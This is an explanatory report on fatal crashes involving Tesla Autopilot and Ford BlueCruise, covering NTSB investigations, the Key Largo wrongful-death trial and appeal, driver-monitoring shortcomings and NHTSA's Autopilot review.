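Those earlier recommendations followed the first of the four crashes. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes that crash, in which a 2015 Model S drove underneath a refrigerated semitrailer crossing a divided highway near Williston on May 7, 2016, killing the car's driver. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to detect a truck crossing in front of the car. No carmaker's technology for the 2016 model year was designed to brake for crossing traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018). The Delray Beach crash of 2019 also involved a crossing truck.

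These two crashes are therefore weak evidence about stopped vehicles. The Williston crash involved a situation the system wasn't designed to handle, while Culver City was a rear-end collision, which AEB is supposed to prevent or soften. The two problems overlap in one respect, because a truck crossing at a right angle has almost no speed along the car's path. A Doppler measurement therefore shows it approaching at the car's own speed, just as it would for a parked truck.

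The NTSB's criticism of driver monitoring in the Williston crash applies beyond that crash. The NTSB explained that driving is a visual task and that a driver can touch the steering wheel without looking at the road. It called steering-wheel torque "a poor surrogate means" of judging engagement. In two of its seven recommendations in 2017, it addressed all makers of Level 2 systems. It asked them to restrict each system to the conditions it was designed for. It also asked them to find better ways of sensing whether the driver is engaged, and to alert a driver who is not.

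The NTSB sent these recommendations to Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. When the Key Largo crash happened in April 2019, Tesla had not added effective limits on where Autopilot could run and still relied on steering-wheel force to monitor drivers. By that August, every company except Tesla had replied about driver monitoring.

### Key Largo: a parked SUV and a foot on the accelerator

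On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road near his home. Away from highways, Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph, but he was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and struck the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

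The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), written before the trial, lists the facts that neither side seriously disputed. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It sounded no warning and did not brake, although its forward collision warning (FCW) and AEB could operate at up to 90 mph. About 66 seconds before the crash, it displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, for no recorded reason, and displayed a visual alert.

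At 62 mph, the car covered 150 feet in those 1.65 seconds. That is barely enough distance for full braking, so the alert came too late for any driver to react and stop the car, and McGee was looking at the floor. He conceded that if he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds before reaching it.

This record shows where the failure occurred more precisely than the Culver City record does. The sensors registered the Tahoe, the software recognised it, and the car had enough road to respond. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said that the car had correctly identified the Tahoe as a hazard outside its lane, and that AEB and FCW were designed to respond only to the rear of a vehicle in the lane ahead. On this account, the car did not respond because of a limit set by engineers, so training the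 detector on more parked SUVs would not have helped.

Tesla said that the detection came from "shadow mode", software that gathers data for future features and has no connection to the brakes or steering. If so, the part of the system that controlled the car may never have received the information. The two sides also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled AEB. They agreed that McGee had pressed the pedal no more than 20% of the way, which left Autopilot engaged to some degree. In a more recent Texas crash, by contrast, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator fully, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

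### The missing crash data

The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, spent years trying to get the car's full record. They asked Tesla for crash logs and for video marked with the car's detections. According to a separate order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla replied that it did not have the car's computers and believed the Florida Highway Patrol had them. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further logs and video that existed, and the dispute was back in court that May.

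The plaintiffs' lawyers eventually turned to the hacker greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. He found the key data within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents, marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received a "collision snapshot" from the car moments after the crash. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025) quotes this account from the Washington Post.

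Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company had been "clumsy" in handling the data but had no reason to hide evidence that helped its case, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. The data helped both sides. They showed that the car had detected people and obstacles without warning the driver, but also that an attentive driver would have had something to react to. Tesla notes that the judge rejected the claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, but it objects that the jury heard so much about the matter.

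### The arguments at trial

The plaintiffs argued that the Model S lacked three features that would have made it reasonably safe, and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. The table summarizes the dispute over these features, based on the pretrial order and Tesla's later motion.

| Missing feature | Plaintiffs' case | Tesla's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on where Autopilot works | The manual said Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on Card Sound Road | Of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only a hands-free Cadillac had such limits |
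| Stronger driver monitoring | Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months without changing his habits | Only four cars used driver-facing cameras, and McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
| Braking for hazards outside the lane | The car detected the Tahoe and did nothing | No car in 2019 would have stopped, and a broader system would brake falsely more often |

Tesla's point about McGee's hands supports the NTSB's 2017 criticism more than it supports Tesla. The car registered a hand on the wheel for a third of a mile while McGee was speeding towards the end of the road, and for part of that distance he was feeling around on the floor. The monitor could not detect that. A camera might have, though perhaps not in time, since even Ford's later camera system waits five seconds before its first alert.

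The lockouts are better evidence. When a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". After a strikeout, McGee would pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, argued that a one-week suspension would have prevented the crash.

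Tesla replied that a week-long suspension would have changed the timing of all the earlier strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. It also attacked Moore's "empirical study" of how drivers respond to suspensions, which consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found the point about timing persuasive but left the jury to decide how much weight to give it. She reasoned that McGee would either have behaved better to avoid a suspension or have carried on and made one more likely. She also observed that Tesla has since adopted seven-day suspensions, which makes it hard for the company to argue that they have no effect.

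Tesla's case is stronger on braking. A road has far more objects beside it than in the lane, so a car that brakes for both will have many more false alarms. Moore himself never firmly said that AEB should have activated. Tesla also said that tests of the most advanced 2019 cars showed none could have avoided the crash at that speed. Before the trial, however, the plaintiffs had objected that Tesla's crash tests did not match the real conditions.

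But although the Tahoe was "out-of-lane," it was directly in the car's path, because the lane ended at the intersection. The car had detected the end of the drivable space. A system can warn a driver who is heading off the end of the road at 62 mph without braking for every car parked on a verge. A false warning also does much less harm than false braking, though Tesla is right that too many warnings teach drivers to ignore them.

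All three disputes involved the question of whether McGee would have crashed anyway. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking", and later accepted that watching for the stop sign was his job. Both of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that his phone could have distracted him without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. In the plaintiffs' favour, McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in 2016 that the radar would trigger braking for any large, dense object even if the cameras could not recognise it. But McGee did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase, and Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. McGee's 23 strikeouts are stronger evidence of overreliance than Tesla's advertising.

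### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and McGee 67% liable, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). It put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

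Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, business groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues that Florida law does not require manufacturers to include features that ordinary buyers would not have expected in 2019, and that penalties this large will discourage companies from offering new safety technology.

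That incentive is real, but liability could also have the opposite effect, because a company that expects to pay part of the cost of foreseeable misuse has a reason to prevent it. Seven-day suspensions require only a cheap software change. The argument is stronger against the size of the punitive award than against liability itself. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to just under $130 million.

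*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page tracking the appeal, lists it as pending. The latest entry is the business groups' brief of July 9, 2026.

### What an investigation and a trial can each establish

The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign blame. Its regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. It can therefore name several causes without deciding how much each one mattered, and include a broken crash cushion that no plaintiff suing Tesla would want to emphasise. It also works faster than the courts. Its Culver City report took 19 months, while the Key Largo verdict came more than six years after the crash.

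The jury had to divide responsibility between the parties and did not explain how it did so. Tesla's 33% share is a judgment about fault in one crash, not an estimate of how often Autopilot causes such crashes, and it doesn't show which missing feature persuaded the jurors. But claims about what would have happened under different conditions were tested more severely at the trial than they usually are in an NTSB report. Tesla's lawyers got the plaintiffs' experts to admit that they could say little about what McGee would have done without Autopilot. By contrast, nobody was cross-examined on the NTSB's statement that ineffective monitoring "facilitated" the Mountain View driver's inattention.

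The NTSB picks crashes it expects to learn from, and lawyers pick cases they think they can win, so neither set is a random sample. Cases that settle produce no public findings. The outcome also depends on who the victim was. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that Benavides was the first such case with a third-party victim. In the suit over the Delray Beach crash, a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages on a record that Tesla calls materially identical to the one in Benavides.

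Investigators and courts both depended heavily on Tesla for evidence. In the Culver City case, Tesla downloaded the performance data and gave it to the NTSB on request. There was less cooperation in the Mountain View inquiry, and the NTSB removed Tesla as a formal party within three weeks of the crash. A court can order a company to hand over evidence it has, but the Key Largo plaintiffs still needed the physical computer and someone outside Tesla who knew how to read it.

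## Two Ford BlueCruise crashes reconstructed from the cars' records

Ford Mustang Mach-Es running hands-free BlueCruise drove into stopped cars in San Antonio on February 24, 2024, and in Philadelphia on March 3. The crashes killed three people, none of them in the Fords. Unlike the Teslas in the earlier inquiries, the Fords had a camera aimed at the driver's face and saved its readings.

Each Ford had three recorders. The event data recorder, in the airbag module, saved the car's speed, steering and pedal use for the five seconds before impact, and whether automatic emergency braking (AEB) had requested braking. The driver monitoring system (DMS) recorded the direction of the driver's gaze five times a second over the same five seconds, and saved one photograph of the driver. The BlueCruise module should have saved two seconds of what the radar and forward camera had detected. Both cars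 also sent some data to Ford wirelessly, including the times of alerts to the driver.

### San Antonio: one second on the road out of five

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, a Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 at 74.7 mph, where the limit was 70. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, the middle of three. The weather was clear, street lights lit all the lanes, and the Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds before impact. Neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid it. The impact rolled the Honda onto its roof, and its driver died.

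The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol level was probably above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the Texas legal limit for driving. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on when it was hit, although neither the Ford driver nor a witness who had just swerved around it remembered seeing any. Police video shows its hazard lights flashing after the crash, and a laboratory found a stretched filament in one of the rear bulbs, which happens when a crash jolts a filament that is already hot.

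The Ford driver was going home to Houston and following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The table shows where he looked in the last five seconds, with distances worked out from the car's speed.

| Time before impact | Where he looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 to 3.6 seconds | Central screen | 1.4 seconds | 550 feet |
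| 3.6 to 3.2 seconds | Road | 0.4 seconds | 390 feet |
| 3.2 to 1.6 seconds | Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 350 feet |
| 1.6 to 1.2 seconds | Road | 0.4 seconds | 175 feet |
| 1.2 to 0.2 seconds | Central screen | 1.0 second | 130 feet |
| 0.2 seconds to impact | Road | 0.2 seconds | 20 feet |

He looked at the road for one of the five seconds. To stop in time, the car had to begin full braking about 1.9 seconds before impact, so only the look that ended 3.2 seconds before impact came early enough. If he had noticed the Honda then, he would have had between 1.3 and 1.7 seconds to react. The NTSB cites a simulator study of manual driving by Horrey and Wickens (2007), in which drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds, and 2 seconds after looking inside for more than 1.6 seconds. By that measure, it was doubtful that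 he could have stopped even then, but he could still have slowed down or changed lanes, as the witness did.

He had a better chance a few seconds earlier. The DMS had alerted him with a light and a chime 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. At the second alert, the Honda was about 880 feet ahead and in plain view. He evidently looked up after that alert, because otherwise the alerts would have escalated, and the car gave none in the last five seconds. But he was soon looking at the screen again. Based on the alerts and his glances, the NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

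### Why the monitor rated him attentive

The DMS's five-second timer normally resets when the driver looks forward for 0.2 seconds, a single reading at the module's recording rate. Each of the driver's looks at the road was long enough to reset it, and his recorded looks at the screen all lasted less than two seconds, so the timer never came close to triggering an alert. The module also rated his attention from his gaze pattern over time and classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

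The driver rated himself the same way. About two weeks later, he told Ford's staff, who had found his post about the crash on an online forum, that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". At the scene he had told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

Because of this reset, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds would never get an alert, despite looking away 96% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 530 feet each time the driver looked away. Ford told the NTSB that resetting the timer sometimes requires a longer look at the road, for instance after an alert to a driver looking at the floor, but that did not apply in San Antonio.

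Shortening the five-second limit would have helped only partly. Under the three-second limit that Euro NCAP expects, the last alert would have come at least two seconds earlier, nearly 1,100 feet from the Honda. But none of the three screen glances listed in the table would have triggered an alert. All were within the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend for a single glance.

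A limit on the total time spent looking away would have been more useful. Euro NCAP also expects a warning when a driver's repeated glances away add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period, and only a forward look of two seconds resets the count. The San Antonio driver's total was well over ten seconds. The data do not show whether he looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts, which would have reset the count, but his looks of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds at the end were too short to do so.

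The camera and its software tracked the driver's gaze well enough for investigators to reconstruct it. The fault was in the rule Ford applied to the readings, which counted any brief forward look as a return to driving. The NTSB concluded that this rule "does not effectively mitigate" distraction.

### What the lost data leave unknown

The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car saved no data about the crash. Ford suggested that the impact may have cut the power before the module could store its data, but the car still had some power when police arrived, because its hazard lights were flashing. The NTSB never found out why the module saved nothing.

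The other two recorders show that AEB was switched on and did not request braking. They do not show whether the radar or the camera detected the Honda, how early or with what confidence, or whether the software classified it as stationary. Nor do they show whether forward collision warning (FCW) activated. The driver told Ford that he remembered no alerts, but he had forgotten the two from the DMS, so his memory is poor evidence of whether FCW activated.

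The camera's detector may have failed to recognise the Honda, or the software may have detected it without reaching the confidence that AEB requires. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) would not have slowed the car in either case, because Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph.

The San Antonio data show that the car did not respond to the Honda, but they don't show whether it detected anything. The NTSB goes a little beyond the data when it takes the missing brake request to mean that the system detected no hazard. Its probable cause also cites the system's inability "to detect and respond to" the Honda. In Philadelphia, however, the same model detected a stopped car and still did not request braking.

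The evidence about the driver is also incomplete. Records for one of his phones show no calls or texts in the three hours before the crash. He had a second phone with an internet-based number. Google owned that number and had not supplied the records for it despite several subpoenas. The gaze data indicate that the central screen was a much more likely distraction than a phone in the last five seconds, but they do not cover the half minute before that.

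### Philadelphia: a stopped car detected 0.4 seconds before impact

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was heading north on Interstate 95 at about 72 mph through a work zone in Philadelphia, where the limit had dropped from 55 mph to 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver was getting out, when the Mach-E hit the Elantra, killing both men.

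The Ford driver, aged 23, had been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash, based on a hospital test three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania's legal limit is 0.08. Another test found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, at a level that could come from recent use or, in a frequent user, much earlier use.

This car's BlueCruise module did save its data. The table shows what the module recorded about the vehicle ahead, alongside the approximate distance to the Elantra, calculated from the Ford's speed.

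| Time before impact | What radar and camera together detected | Distance to the Elantra | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 and 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle 233 feet ahead, 15 to 16 feet to the right | 209 to 187 feet | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle | 167 to 62 feet | None |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead | 42 feet | None |
| 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle 26 feet ahead | 21 feet | None |
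| Last 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle | Under 21 feet | FCW requested, but no braking |

The moving vehicle was almost certainly a Hyundai Genesis that had been ahead of the Ford in the left lane. Its driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The tyre marks agree with the position in the Ford's data. After the Genesis left the Ford's path, the module recorded no vehicle for more than a second while the Ford covered about 100 feet towards the Elantra. The module stores data only on the vehicle that the software treats as being ahead in the lane, so the software could have been tracking the Elantra without yet having identified it as something in the Ford's way.

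The camera's part of the failure is clearer. An image from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead, with what looks like a person standing beside it. The camera system reported no threat at any point, and its checks for a blocked lens found nothing wrong. The car was in view, so the software either failed to recognise it or failed to classify it as a threat. The person would not have triggered braking either, because pedestrian detection works only up to 50 mph, according to Ford's manual.

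The software gave the stationary vehicle a confidence score of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and AEB requires a 5. It had also given the Genesis a 0, so the score may measure confidence that the car needs to brake rather than confidence that a vehicle is there. FCW has no such threshold, which explains why the software requested a warning but no braking. The module does not record whether the car gave the warning, but with less than 0.2 seconds left, a warning could not have helped.

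Late detection mattered more in this crash than AEB's strict threshold. Even if AEB had started braking as soon as the software detected the Elantra, the car would have lost only about 5 mph before impact, because the brakes need 0.2 of the remaining 0.4 seconds to reach full force. To stop in time from 71 mph, the car would have had to begin full braking 1.8 seconds before impact, when the software was still tracking the Genesis.

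The Ford also sped up slightly, from 70.7 to 72.3 mph over the last 1.2 seconds. The NTSB describes its speed as nearly constant and draws no conclusion from the increase. But the increase would fit cruise control returning to a higher set speed after the Genesis had left the lane, as Tesla's system did in Culver City. The Ford had been traveling at 78 mph under BlueCruise a minute and a half earlier.

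Whether the driver could have avoided the crash is harder to judge than in San Antonio. The road curved and rose slightly but allowed a view of at least 524 feet, or five seconds at 71 mph, though the Genesis blocked that view for an unknown part of the time. The NTSB still concluded that the Ford driver had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and start to avoid it. Its reasoning is more convincing for a driver obeying the 45 mph limit, who would have had up to 7.9 seconds and needed only 80 feet to stop. The swerving Genesis would have warned an attentive driver at 72 mph, but that driver might still have hit the Elantra.

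### A phone held in front of the road

The Philadelphia car's driver-monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash and rated her attentive with high confidence. Its photograph from two seconds before impact shows her sitting upright with both eyes open and her forearms resting on the steering wheel. At the edge of the picture, her left hand holds a dark, straight-edged object, with the thumb wrapped around it.

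The NTSB suspected that the driver had been looking at a phone. In November 2024, investigators tested this at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, using a parked 2022 Mach-E and a live view from the driver monitoring system (DMS) camera. They adjusted the steering column and positioned a volunteer until the camera's picture matched the one from the crash. The volunteer then looked at markers on and below the windshield, and at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel in both orientations. Investigators noted how the DMS classified his gaze each time.

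Without the phone, the DMS correctly classified a look at the top of the steering wheel as a look at the instruments. When the driver looked at the phone, held upright or sideways, the DMS classified his gaze as directed at the windshield, and therefore as attentive. The camera is mounted on the steering column, and its view does not cover objects between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze but cannot detect a phone in the way.

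The DMS classified looks at markers just below the windshield as off the road in nearly every case, so it was not treating every roughly forward gaze as attentive. The exception was one marker that the volunteer had to move his head to see around the sideways phone. For that marker, the reading alternated between the instruments and the windshield.

The test used only one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. It is good evidence that the driver could have used a phone without getting an alert, but it cannot show that she was using one. Her phone records list a five-second outgoing call nine minutes before the crash and no call or text at the time of impact. Neither the NTSB nor the police could examine the phone, so she might have been using an app that leaves no trace in those records. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, a CarComplaints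 article, reports that she told a state trooper she may have passed out. The photograph shows her eyes open two seconds before impact, which makes it less likely that she had passed out by then, but she could still have been too drunk to react.

She had received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash, and the car registered her eyes back on the road three seconds later. The NTSB thinks she probably held the phone where she did to avoid more alerts. That is plausible, though the timing would be much the same if she had raised the phone only for comfort. In either case, the DMS treated a forward gaze as attention to the road.

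### The probable causes

In both crashes, the NTSB listed the driver's failure to respond first among the causes and attributed it partly to overreliance on BlueCruise. In San Antonio, the immediate reason for that failure was distraction, probably by the navigation screen. The Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane, which may have been due to its driver's drinking.

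In Philadelphia the reasons were the driver's impairment by alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and distraction, probably by the phone. Her speed, 27 mph over the limit, contributed. So did Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise, which allowed her to drive that fast.

The NTSB's probable cause for the Philadelphia crash does not mention the car's failure to detect the Elantra in time, even though the evidence for such a failure is much better there than in San Antonio. The NTSB discusses the failure elsewhere in the report and concludes that both crashes were probably beyond what the Fords' collision-avoidance systems could handle. Neither probable cause mentions the driver monitoring system, although the NTSB found faults in it in both cases.

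The evidence of overreliance is stronger for the San Antonio driver than for the Philadelphia driver. He had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and shown Ford's staff that he understood BlueCruise. He had also gone back to looking at the screen after two alerts. The NTSB does not know how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with the system, and it infers overreliance mainly from the earlier alert and the position of the phone. A driver that drunk, with a phone in her hand, could well have crashed without BlueCruise.

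In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy told the board meeting of March 31, 2026, that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids its lane centring because "I will get distracted." Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who testified against Tesla in the Key Largo case, told Newsday before the meeting that drivers who take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving as well.

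Newsday also reported that the Philadelphia driver had been charged with homicide by driving under the influence, and that the case had no trial date as of late March 2026.

### How Ford combined the features

The Mach-E had a feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that could have slowed the car in Philadelphia. It reads speed-limit signs with the forward camera, compares them with a stored map and adjusts the cruising speed. If the two disagree, it uses the camera's reading. The feature is optional during BlueCruise, and a driver who uses it can set it to cruise at up to 20 mph above the limit.

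The NTSB infers that the feature was off in Philadelphia, because with the limit at 45 mph it would have held the car to 65 mph at most. None of the car's recorders stores whether the feature was on or what limit it had detected. The stored map still gave the old limit of 55 mph, so if the camera had missed the work-zone signs, the feature could have allowed 75 mph. But the NTSB's inference is probably right, because the signs were clearly visible and the car had earlier been going 78 mph, which would have exceeded even that maximum if the limit there was also 55 mph.

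Switching the feature on would not have been enough by itself. At 65 mph, the driver would have been able to see the Elantra for at most 5.5 seconds, half a second more than at 71. A car that kept to 45 mph would have helped more. Based on the Mach-E's results in track tests at lower speeds, the NTSB thinks the collision-avoidance systems would then have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

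The work zone did not change how BlueCruise operated. Ford's software checks lane width and curve sharpness, and the narrowed 11-foot lanes were still wide enough. A lower speed limit does not restrict hands-free driving, and it affects the car's speed only if Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control is on. When the road becomes more complicated, the software does not shorten the time a driver may look away. The NTSB listed as deficiencies hands-free driving in work zones with reduced limits, the optional speed control, and its 20 mph tolerance.

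The NTSB also objected that drivers can switch off AEB and continue to use BlueCruise. This criticism is reasonable, since switching off AEB removes a safeguard when drivers may be paying less attention, but the option did not affect these crashes because both drivers had left AEB on. The NTSB called the 113 mph maximum in BlueCruise's hands-on mode "clearly excessive", but noted that it was not a factor in either crash.

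The NTSB praised some of Ford's choices. Ford's software limits hands-free driving to mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, without relying on the driver to follow the restriction. The NTSB had asked other carmakers for such limits in 2017, before Ford sold cars with partial automation. It also considers a camera combined with a steering-force sensor better than the sensor alone, though in hands-free mode Ford monitors engagement only with the camera. It liked that BlueCruise lets drivers make small steering corrections without switching the system off, which may help keep them involved.

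None of these features prevented the two crashes. Both happened on roads Ford had approved for hands-free driving. The San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver appears to have been resting her forearms on it. The NTSB notes that Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, two organisations that test cars, had both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors.

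### The recommendations and Ford's position

The NTSB made two recommendations to Ford, H-26-5 and H-26-6. In the first, it asks Ford to change the DMS so that the system warns drivers whose short distractions add up over a longer period, distinguishes a look at the road from a look at an object in front of it, and times its alerts to keep drivers' eyes off the road as briefly as possible. These alerts should engage more than one sense from the start. Currently, a driver looking at the instrument panel gets only a visual alert at first, and the chime follows three seconds later.

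Counting short distractions appears to need only a software change, since the camera already supplies the gaze data. Detecting the phone may be harder, because the Philadelphia driver was holding hers outside the present camera's view. Software could perhaps recognise the visible edge of a phone or the position of a driver's hands, as Euro NCAP's requirements for detecting phone use suggest, but a second camera or a different mounting might be necessary.

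In its second recommendation, the NTSB asks Ford to keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is running and to set speed tolerances for Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control that account for what the system can do and how complex the traffic and road are. It does not explicitly ask Ford to keep the speed feature always on, although it criticised Ford for making the feature optional. A smaller tolerance would not have slowed the Philadelphia car if drivers could still leave the feature off.

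Both recommendations apply to new vehicles, so Ford could follow them fully without changing the cars already on the road. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring from every maker of partially automated cars, which would prevent Ford's competitors from gaining an advantage by monitoring drivers less intrusively. In the statement announcing the findings, Homendy said, "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology" (NTSB, 2026).

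Ford says that BlueCruise is not a crash-avoidance system and that AEB supplements the driver. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* quotes the company as saying that the two systems "do not replace the driver's attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle". This accurately describes Level 2, and both drivers had clearly neglected their part. It answers the criticism of the DMS less well, because Ford installed that system to detect such neglect, and it classified both drivers as attentive in the last five seconds before each crash.

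In December 2026, after the report, Ford announced a second generation of BlueCruise for the Fathom, an electric pickup due in 2027. *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* (Levin) reports that the truck will drive itself from a highway's on-ramp to its off-ramp under the driver's supervision. *The price is really the point* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says Ford will fit the necessary hardware to every Fathom, including the $28,350 version. The system will therefore reach buyers of cheaper vehicles, and if it had a timer that resets after 0.2 seconds, the problem would be more widespread than it was in the Mach-E.

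Ford also announced that its customers had driven a billion hands-free miles in five years. According to Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, the latest version is BlueCruise 1.4. Both cars in the crashes ran version 1.0, so the NTSB's findings about detection in them may not apply to newer cars. The mileage figure does not show whether newer cars are safer, because it comes without a crash count or a comparison with attentive drivers on the same roads.

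## NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes and the recall that followed

The NTSB and the courts examined crashes individually, but NHTSA looked for a pattern because it has to decide whether a defect affects a whole fleet. Between 2021 and 2024, its defects office reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. The recall changed how Autopilot supervises drivers but did not improve how the cars detect obstacles.

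### Sixteen crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA opened the investigation, numbered PE21-020, on August 13, 2021. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes since January 2018, including the one in Culver City. In each, a Tesla hit at least one vehicle at a scene where emergency crews were working. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, and the scenes had markings such as flashing lights, flares, cones and an illuminated arrow board. All the drivers had been using Autopilot or its cruise control as they approached.

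NHTSA wrote at the outset that the driver "still holds primary responsibility" for spotting obstacles, but said it would assess both how well the cars detect and respond to objects and how Tesla keeps drivers engaged. Its published findings deal almost entirely with the drivers.

In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then it had dropped one crash, in which the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on, and added six, some involving road-maintenance trucks, for a total of sixteen. All sixteen happened on controlled-access highways, where Tesla recommended using Autopilot, so they can't be blamed on drivers using the system on the wrong roads.

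NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that forward collision warning (FCW) activated immediately before impact in most of the sixteen crashes, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car travels about 820 feet in that time and needs about 185 feet to stop.

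These figures are also evidence about the cars, though they are mostly cited as evidence about drivers. If a warning sounded in most of the crashes, the software in those cars had detected something by then, much as the Culver City car detected the fire truck half a second before hitting it. In most of the sixteen crashes, then, the software probably detected the vehicle ahead too late or decided too late to respond, rather than failing to detect it at all. It is hard to conclude more because NHTSA did not publish when each warning sounded or how much the braking slowed each car.

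NHTSA counts any crash in which the system was running at some point in the preceding 30 seconds, so its statistics include crashes in which Autopilot shut off in the last second before impact. Shutting off that late was also useless as a handover, because no driver can take in the situation and stop a car within a second.

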